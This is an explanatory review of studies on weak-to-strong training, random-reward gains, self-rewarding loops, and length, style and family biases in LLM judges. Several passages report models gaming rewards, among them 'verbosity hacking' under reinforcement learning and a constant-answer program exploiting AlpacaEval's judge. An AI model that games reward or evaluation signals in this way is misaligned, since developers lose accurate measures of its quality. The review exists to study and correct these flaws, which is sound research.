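A weak model can also comment on a stronger model's work instead of supplying solutions. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B answered 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and revised its answers after reading criticism from Qwen3-1.7B. Its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems. Phi-4-14B gained more from the comments of the much smaller Phi-4-mini, rising from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, in which a program checks whether a reply obeys instructions such as a word limit.

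These scores compare a revised answer with an unrevised one. The experiment had no run in which the strong model revised its answer without criticism, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the critic and how much from the second attempt.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to produce, without criticism, the answers it would have given with it. On IFEval the average rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, and the gain lasted to the end of training. On science questions, with a 1.7B critic and a 4B student, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after the sixth of ten rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the last. With only 121 test questions, a one-point gain is too small to be meaningful, and picking the best round by its test score overstates the method's benefit. The researchers also kept a criticism only if it passed a relevance check and led to a correct revised answer, so the training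 signal came partly from the answer key.

### Chess players and the vote hidden in their games

All these students had some mathematical skill before the weak model taught them, and Burns and colleagues' chess students also started with some relevant skill. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, removed this complication by training chess models from scratch to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. The training data included the moves and results, but not the rules or the players' ratings.

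A rating estimates playing strength from results, and under the usual formula a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers then rated the models through 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths. The first two reached roughly 1500, clearly surpassing every player they had learned from, but the third did no better than its best teachers.

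The result depends on how the model turns its predictions into moves. It assigns a probability *p* to each possible move, and a setting called the temperature, τ, adjusts these probabilities before the model picks one:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the model plays each move about as often as the humans did, and near τ = 0 it always plays the most likely move.

Suppose 100 players face a position with one good move. Forty of them find it, and the other sixty split evenly among fifteen bad moves, with four players choosing each. The model picks the good move 40% of the time at τ = 1 and 87% of the time at τ = 0.5, and the figure approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. Lowering τ favors the most common move, which here is the good one because the mistakes are spread over many alternatives.

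Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealized setting, a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher without lowering the temperature. At a temperature of 1, it plays like an average of its teachers, and an average can't exceed the best of them. In the experiments, too, the models surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures. Most of the benefit of low temperatures came from large improvements in a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players lose games through occasional blunders that other weak players would not make.

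The vote fails if the players who err make the same mistake. If all sixty of them do, a low-temperature model makes that mistake every time and does worse than the players as a group, who avoided it 40% of the time. This may be why the third model, trained on the 1500 dataset, did not surpass its teachers. In common positions, players' moves varied most in the 1000 dataset, less in the 1300 dataset and least in the 1500 dataset. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than carelessness. With only three datasets, this explanation is plausible but not well tested.

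A single language model is a less promising teacher in this respect than a crowd of chess players, because if it always mishandles the same kind of fraction, a thousand of its solutions will repeat the mistake. Its random errors do cancel out, but the teacher can remove those itself by answering each question several times and taking the most common answer. A student that only matches this vote has removed the teacher's random errors without learning to solve anything the teacher couldn't. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about their chess models, which they present as evidence of error removal, not of new abstract reasoning.

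### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A final-answer check tests only the last line of a solution. Bansal and colleagues read 50 MATH solutions with correct final answers from each model and found faulty reasoning 7 percentage points more often in the 9B model's solutions. On GSM8K the difference was 2 points. Samples of 50 are too small to establish either gap, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's check of a sample of 500 showed similar trends.

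Weak teachers are more exposed to this problem because more of their attempts are badly reasoned. Suppose that 5% of badly reasoned attempts reach the right answer by luck. If a teacher reasons correctly on 60% of its attempts, another 2% of attempts pass by luck, so about 3% of the passing solutions are faulty. If it reasons correctly on only 20%, another 4% pass by luck, and one passing solution in six is faulty. Sampling more solutions doesn't change that share.

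Checking computer programs with incomplete tests has the same weakness. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* reports that on two popular coding benchmarks, less accurate models also produced more wrong programs that passed the tests. Past a certain point, more attempts therefore cannot make a weak model match a sufficiently strong one.

Students could learn bad reasoning from the faulty solutions. *Learning to Reason by Failing* found that training on model-written solutions with correct answers can strengthen misleading patterns, until adding data stops helping or makes results worse. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* deliberately added errors to the answer check while training small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, and accuracy stayed lower even with much more computation.

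Bansal and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to check the reasoning behind their students' correct answers, which an answer key can't do. It found faults no more often in students trained on the weaker model's data than in those trained on the stronger model's. Gemini and Gemma come from the same company, but both versions of each student were Gemma models, so any favouritism should have affected both alike. The higher accuracy of the weakly taught students therefore probably doesn't come from lucky answers.

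### Gains from random rewards

A larger doubt concerns the test questions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores each 1 or 0, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the program's score with progressively worse substitutes, ending with a coin toss. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the student model in Yuan and colleagues' headline result. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500 in Shao, Li and colleagues' set-up.

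| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, about as weak a teacher as possible, produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct answers. The effect mostly disappeared in Llama and OLMo models, which improved little or got worse under the uninformative rewards. It also shrank on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. Correct answers had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

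Shao and colleagues think the training brought out a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning, without running it. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, and the share with code rose from 65% to over 90% under the uninformative rewards. More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain, because if both accuracies had stayed the same, using code in every solution would have raised the overall score only from 49.4% to 60.9%, a little over half of the gain from coin tosses.

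In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to "clipping", a rule that limits how far one training step can change a probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. A token at 0.85 would have a ceiling of 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the rule never blocks its increases. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally often, but clipping blocks some of these changes unevenly, so the model drifts towards whatever it was already likely to write.

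### Memorized questions and low starting scores

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept that account of clipping but think the drift is towards memorized answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. It completed none of the problems word for word on a test set released in May 2025.

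The researchers also generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. When they trained the Qwen model on these, correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards produced little or no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers ruined it. This is good evidence that the random-reward gains depend on the test, but weaker evidence that memory is the cause. Long arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and the training used a graded reward for near misses instead of a plain 1 or 0.

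Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with both explanations. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything directly. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen line, which would mean that contamination in Qwen's mathematics models can't explain all the gains. But their experiments also rely mainly on MATH-500. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm, and who attribute the gains others reported to quirks of the training method and the evaluation.

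Part of the gain may come from understated starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the "before" scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models, and found discrepancies. Wu and colleagues found that the usual chat formatting sharply lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy it had without the formatting. The papers on weak teachers show the same problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts at 49.4% on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiments and at 60.2% in Yuan and colleagues'. Both scores were measured before any training, so the 10.8-point gap comes from differences in prompting and scoring.

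*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, treats the cause of the random-reward gains as an open question, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. Whatever the cause, a large gain by a Qwen model on MATH-500 is poor evidence that anyone taught it mathematics.

The other tests in Yuan and colleagues' paper help in judging their result. Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, shows almost no sign of having leaked. Wu and colleagues' model could complete only 0.4% of its questions when given the first 60% of the text. On this test, the same 7B student rose from 13.6% to 39.7% after learning from the 1.5B teacher's correct solutions, while the teacher scored 21.3%. Memory is unlikely to explain that. A low starting score caused by formatting could account for some of the rise, but not for the student's 18-point lead over its teacher.

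### How much of the gain belongs to the teacher

The best of these results show that students got more answers right. But the answer key, the format of the solutions and what the student had already learned all contribute to that improvement, so it doesn't measure what the teacher knew. Most of the experiments change several of these factors at once.

Bansal and colleagues come closest to isolating the teacher's effect, because they gave the same student the same answer key and changed only which model wrote the solutions. The weaker model supplied more correct solutions, and more varied ones, for the same budget. Its advantage disappeared when both models wrote the same number of solutions. In Yuan and colleagues' study, applying reinforcement learning directly to the student did slightly better than the best weak teaching, 80.2% against 79.0%. Weak teaching took about 25 times less computing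 time by their estimate, although the teacher's own reinforcement learning had already taken computing time.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards as a control, to measure how much a model can improve without any information about which answers are correct. One of its experiments trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. With this control, a teacher gets credit only for improvement beyond what random rewards produce. By that measure, even perfectly correct rewards accounted for only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained on MATH-500 in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

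No such control exists for the 18.8 points that Yuan and colleagues' student gained on the same test. The closest is a student trained only on solutions with wrong answers, which gained 10 points. Those solutions still contained many sound steps, so some of the 10 points came from the teacher's mathematics. Training a student on long, well-formatted solutions paired with the wrong problems would give a better estimate of how much that mathematics contributed.

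## Models taught by their earlier selves, and the preference for long answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model score its own answers to open-ended requests, then trained on those scores to produce the next round's model. (This is a different team from the Yuan and colleagues who studied reasoning teachers.) The teacher is the student from one round earlier, so beating the teacher means beating the model that the round started from.

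The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% for the first model to 20.4% for the third. Over the same rounds, the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. Some or all of the gain might therefore be due to the judge's preference for long answers.

### How a model marks its own work

The researchers started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and on 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. A model had written the scoring examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as human raters. Human preferences therefore entered the process once, at the start. The result was the round 1 model, and each later round went as follows:

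1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of five, three times over, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt become a training pair.
5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

The scoring instructions tell the judge to add a point for each of five qualities, including covering a substantial part of the question and answering it "directly and comprehensively". They also call for answers without extraneous information, but a judge following them still has some reason to prefer the fuller answer.

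Two other models served as judges. Claude 2 compared successive versions during training to help decide when to stop, and GPT-4 judged the finished models.

Besides the judge, the training method can also make answers longer. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) measured DPO's training loss on 1,000 sampled pairs and found it larger when the preferred answer was the longer one. It concludes that DPO therefore optimizes more strongly on those pairs, which pushes the model towards longer answers. When training runs in a loop, any such push is repeated in every round.

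### Longer answers and flat test scores

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length, characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average of nine benchmarks with known answers, including GSM8K | 64.4% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

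On tasks with known answers, the later models did slightly worse. Seven of the nine scores fell between rounds 1 and 3, one stayed level and one rose by less than a point. Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained, and note that the training prompts had little to do with these skills. Five of the nine tests also measure which of several given options the model assigns the highest probability, a very different task from writing a helpful letter.

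Mathematics allows a closer comparison, because both kinds of judge scored it. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, GPT-4's average grade for the model's mathematics answers rose from 3.05 to 3.50 out of 10. On GSM8K, where a program checks the answer, accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Neither change is conclusive, since MT-Bench has only ten mathematics questions and the GSM8K fall could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the model got better at mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics.

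For each of 50 prompts, three of the paper's authors compared an answer from each round with one from a model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 human-written answers, without knowing which model had written which. The majority vote decided each comparison. Later rounds won by larger margins, as they did when GPT-4 judged. With 50 prompts, the margin of error is up to 14 points either way, and the raters could easily see that some answers were much longer. The comparison supports GPT-4's ranking, but it can't separate quality from length, since both judges saw the same long answers. The researchers name length as a possible factor.

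The model's growing agreement with human rankings of other people's answers is the better evidence of a real improvement. Ranking answers doesn't directly involve writing long ones, although the model could also come to agree more with the raters by favoring longer answers, as they do.

### How length control works

Dubois and colleagues developed length control for AlpacaEval a few months later. It estimates what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the reference model's. The method fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

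$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(a + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + d_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. The term *a* is the tested model's general advantage over the reference model, and *d<sub>x</sub>* adjusts for how hard prompt *x* is for the tested model. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on the tested model. The tanh function levels off, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the tenth.

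After fitting the regression, the method sets the length term to zero, recalculates the chance of winning for every prompt and averages the results. Suppose *a* and *d<sub>x</sub>* sum to −1, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is 40%, compared with 27% when the length term is zero.

The adjusted scores agree better with human judgments on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold.

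Dubois and colleagues also told the same models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the reference model) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

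For GPT-4 Turbo, the correction removed most of the effect. For the other two, the range narrowed only from about 14 or 15 points to 12, though 12 points is a smaller change relative to their higher scores. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found something similar with a small Llama 3 model, whose length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers. A length-controlled gain of five or six points can therefore still come from a change in length.

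### How much of the self-rewarding gain is length

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* came out before length control and reports only raw win rates. It presents its round 3 model, at 20.4%, as better than Claude 2 at 17.2% and the June 2023 GPT-4 at 15.8%, but those two models write answers less than half as long. With length control, they score 28.2% and 30.2%. The round 3 model's score would probably fall a little, because its answers are longer than the reference model's 2,049 characters, so the claim that it overtook the other two almost certainly fails.

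The gain between rounds is harder to assess, but a rough estimate from the AlpacaEval leaderboard suggests that length control would remove all of it. Two models on the leaderboard with answers of about 2,500 to 2,600 characters dropped by 3.5 and 4.9 points under length control. A shift of the same size on the regression's scale would put the round 3 model at 17% or 18%. Claude 2 and the June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were about as long as the round 1 model's, rose under length control, and a similar shift would put the round 1 model at 17% to 20%.

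The estimate could be far off, because φ differs from model to model. The score of Guanaco-7B, a weak model with fairly short answers, didn't change under length control. If the round 1 model had behaved like Guanaco, seven or eight of the original 10.5 points would remain.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) provides a cleaner test because its researchers reran the loop with a control on answer length. They started from the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct and changed how the loop picks its pairs. For the preferred answer, they treated all answers scoring near the top as equally good and took the shortest, rather than the highest-scoring one. For the rejected answer, they took the longest of those near the bottom. If the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and each band covers 40% of that range, the preferred answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.2, and the rejected answer is the longest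 one scoring 3.8 or less.

The method is named for an added step in which the model compares pairs of its own verdicts, decides which is better, and trains on that choice too, so that it improves as a judge.

| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.47% | 25.10% | 1,943 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
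| Meta-rewarding, round 4 | 39.44% | 39.45% | 2,003 |

Answers grew by only 3%, so length can't explain gains of 10 and 14 points. A model can learn from its earlier self to write answers that GPT-4 prefers at equal length. The paper's headline gain is larger, from 22.9% to 39.4%, because its baseline is a published score for the original Llama model. The researchers measured that model at 24.6%, and a round of supervised fine-tuning before the loop added about another point.

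However, the gains depend a good deal on the test. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, self-rewarding raised the score from 24.2% to 27.3% and meta-rewarding raised it to 29.1%, with margins of error of about 2 points each. All three of the paper's tests of answer quality use GPT-4 as the judge. Mathematics was again among the categories that hardly improved.

When the researchers switched off the brake on length for the fourth round of self-rewarding, the raw win rate rose by 1.5 points and the length-controlled rate fell by 0.2. By the length-controlled measure, that round's apparent progress came entirely from longer answers. With a stronger brake, the raw rate fell by 2.6 points and the length-controlled rate rose by 1. Someone choosing between these versions by raw win rate would therefore have kept the one that was worse by the length-controlled measure.

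The model's own scores became less useful as it trained. After two rounds of learning to judge, the average score it gave had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, even though the answers came from the same model. When it compared two of its own judgments, it chose the one with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63% a round earlier. The researchers trained it as a judge only in the first two rounds.

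Other work also suggests that length affects scores. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes a method that repeats DPO with a penalty on long answers and reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% against a preview version of GPT-4, roughly a tie. In *How2Everything* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to write step-by-step instructions by reinforcement learning. It scored 67.0 with answers averaging 149 tokens when the reward had no term for length, and 48.6 with answers averaging 97 tokens when it had one. The researchers call the difference "verbosity hacking".

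### Whether the correction removes useful detail

Longer answers are sometimes better because they are more complete. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length and asked five model judges to compare the versions. The judges correctly chose the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides an answer's quality into its "information mass" and its general desirability.

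The regression can't separate a judge's preference for length from a preference for the better content that long answers may contain. Suppose a model writes three full paragraphs when it knows a subject and two vague sentences when it doesn't. Its long answers win because they are informed, but the regression attributes part of their success to length. Setting the length term to zero then removes credit the model earned for its knowledge.

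Dubois and colleagues found an extreme version of the same problem. They cut GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters and left the strong ones alone. The regression attributed the losses to the short answers and predicted much better results at normal length, raising the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The method now penalizes large values of the length coefficient φ, which lowers the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

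Length-controlled win rates estimate how often a model would win if the answers were equally long, which a user may not care about. If part of the extra text is useful, a fair score for a long-winded model lies between its raw and length-controlled win rates.

### Headings, lists and bold text

Formatting can also win votes. In August 2024 the group behind Chatbot Arena added answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases to the regression that turns visitors' votes into a ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which measures the difference between two answers on each feature relative to their combined total, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different.

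Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, a length advantage of that size would raise the chance of winning an even match from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

A modest effect per vote can still move a model many places in a crowded ranking. With all four controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These were human votes, so the preference for style isn't limited to models. LMSYS warns that length may correlate with real quality, a caveat that also applies to AlpacaEval. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the controls to emoji and emotional tone.

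Arena-Hard also has a version of style control. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) tests it by instructing models to be detailed or chatty, or to use as much or as little formatting as possible, and comparing their scores with and without style control.

Such controls correct only for the features their designers thought to include. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a program giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 by exploiting the judge. Nobody suspects that the self-rewarding models' win rates came from anything like this, but a high win rate doesn't guarantee good answers, even after length control. *Style Outweighs Substance* tested model judges more broadly and found that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of alignment.

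### How biased more recent judges are

AlpacaEval's judge dates from 2023, and newer models differ widely in how much they favor length and formatting. Soumik tested five of them on pairs of answers that should have tied. In 50 pairs, one answer was a copy of the other padded to almost three times its length without new facts. In other pairs, the answers had the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text). The scores below are the share of verdicts for the padded or formatted answer minus the share against it, so 0 means no preference.

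| Judge | Preference for padding | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on the padding scores is up to 0.28, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 may have no preference about length. Claude's strong preference for formatting shows that a judge can be biased toward formatting without being biased toward length. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

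In a harder test, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Toward robust LLM-based judges*) took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, had a model shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one, and measured the share of each judge's correct verdicts that flipped. The share was 66.0% for GPT-3.5, 30.5% for o4-mini, 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.0% for Kimi-K2 and 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they instead gave the worse answer attractive formatting, Claude's share rose to 22.1% and o4-mini's fell to 13.7%. Because shortening a good answer can make it worse, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard pairs where the original preference no longer seemed right.

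Length also matters when nobody has tampered with the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 newspaper articles. Four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, preferred the longer summary in 74% of the pairs they decided, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held all summaries to about 10% of the article's length, the longer one won 57% of the time. Some of the longer summaries may have deserved to win, since a longer summary can hold more facts.

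The best evidence that judges don't always favor long answers comes from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges on MT-Bench answers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For every judge, the correlation between its verdicts and the answers' difference in length was below 0.011, practically zero.

That near-zero correlation is hard to reconcile with the other results. The 21 judges include Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which favored padded answers most strongly in Soumik's test. They also include GPT-4o-mini, one of the four judges in the newspaper study, where the correlation was about 0.25. Norman and colleagues used a single set of grading instructions, and real answers differ in quality as well as length, which may hide a preference that padded copies reveal. The newest judges may well be less influenced by length,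 but a near-zero correlation on one benchmark isn't enough to show that a particular judge is free of length bias on another.

Some judges now make the opposite error and favor concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems. AllenAI's 8B model picked the correct solution 81% of the time when that solution was concise and 56% when it was wordy. DeBERTa, an older model, did better when the correct solution was wordy, picking it 84% of the time, compared with 50% when it was concise.

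A student can also pick up this bias. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a model judge chose the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs where its repeated verdicts agreed. After DPO on 240 such pairs, the student's typical answer shrank from 237 characters to 75, and the researchers rejected that version. Adding a small amount of supervised fine-tuning kept answers at about 156 characters.

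## Students whose teacher is related to the judge

Developers often have a strong model write training answers, then use the same model or a close relative to judge the student. The judge may then score the student too highly because the student has picked up habits the judge favors. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this bias in *Preference Leakage*. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders often can't tell which models were trained by a relative of the judge.

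Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. The teachers were stronger than the students, so the experiment tests judging but not weak teaching. Before this fine-tuning, both student models had only been pretrained, which limits the influence of other chat models. The three teachers then judged the students against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

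### How to score leakage

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o and Gemini each favored their own Mistral student. GPT-4o preferred its student to Gemini's on 55.1% of prompts, while Gemini, given the same answers, preferred GPT-4o's student on only 36.8%.

The leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge than with the two judges on average:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{A}-\bar w_A}{\bar w_A}+\frac{w_{B}-\bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right)$$

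Here *w<sub>A</sub>* is student A's win rate when its own teacher judges, and *w̄<sub>A</sub>* is the average of its win rates from both judges. In the example, GPT-4o's student averages 45.95% and Gemini's averages 54.05%. When its own teacher judges, each student's win rate is 9.15 points above its average. That is 19.9% of the first average and 16.9% of the second, so the score is their mean, 18.4%.

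If the students are about equally good and there are no ties, the score roughly equals the gap between the two judges' win rates, which was 18.3 points here. If both judges are equally biased, each adds about half of this gap. The last column of the table applies this rule to the AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Judge's relation to the teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average | Rough boost on AlpacaEval 2, points |
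|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% | 9 |
| The judge had taught the teacher, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% | 10 |
| The judge had taught the teacher, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% | 13 |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% | 4 |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 1 |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote the answers for a new Mistral student, and the bias persisted despite this extra step. For the "same series" row, GPT-4 Turbo judged in place of GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The last row used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Its low score may partly reflect noisier verdicts, since a judge that often guesses will show less of any bias it has.

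All five rows come from a single pair of Mistral students, one that started from GPT-4o's answers and one that started from Gemini's, and other pairs gave very different results. When GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students, the average score was −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen. When Llama and Gemini did the same, the averages were 16.4% for Mistral and 21.9% for Qwen. Three people also compared the students' answers on 100 prompts. Relative to their choices, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least, so Gemini probably accounts for much of the leakage in the table.

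The exact percentages also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. Rewording them moved the same-model score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

### What the student picks up

Leakage depends heavily on what the teacher supplies. When the related model wrote the answers and the student imitated them, the average score was 23.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the model only chose the better of two answers and the student learned from that choice through DPO. When the student saw four of the model's answers as examples in its prompt, the score was −2.7%.

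This is reassuring for experiments in which the teacher only labels pairs. A teacher that writes the preferred answers might pass on more of its style even under DPO, but Li and colleagues did not test that combination. Mixing in other training data reduced the leakage, but they found no safe threshold, since leakage rose steadily with the related model's share of the data. Smaller students tended to show more leakage, perhaps because they learn a teacher's format more easily than its knowledge.

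The judges did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers, so any favouritism didn't depend on being able to identify them. But the answers did carry a recognizable trace of the teacher, since a small classifier trained for the purpose correctly identified which of three teachers a student had learned from 82.4% of the time.

Much of that trace is in the style, formatting and wording of the students' answers. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers to remove one of these at a time while keeping the content. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. Leakage was also smallest on mathematical questions, where judging is less subjective.

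### Family preference without a training link

A judge may favour models from its own family even if none of them taught the student. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families. With six pairs, two answer orders and four judges, that made 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own answers.

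A judge from the best family will support that family more than the other three even if it is perfectly fair. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others therefore isn't enough to show bias. In a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each family of answers, this comparison is between cells in the same row.

The column comparison avoids this problem by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. For example, it tests whether Qwen's answers get more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three judges.

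| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Column comparison, points | Row comparison, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

Qwen's and Yi's judges are equally biased, but the row comparison makes Qwen's look heavily biased and Yi's look fair. This is because the row comparison mostly reflects how strong each family's answers are, and Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. The comparison's results had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall strength.

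The algebra shows why. Write the support that judge *j* gives family *c* as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where *b<sub>c</sub>* is the quality of family *c*'s answers relative to the average and *γ<sub>jc</sub>* is any extra support from that particular judge. Both sum to zero across the families, and *γ* also sums to zero across the judges. For family *f*, the row comparison then gives 4/3 × (*b<sub>f</sub>* + *γ<sub>ff</sub>*), which includes quality. The column comparison gives 4/3 × *γ<sub>ff</sub>*, which doesn't.

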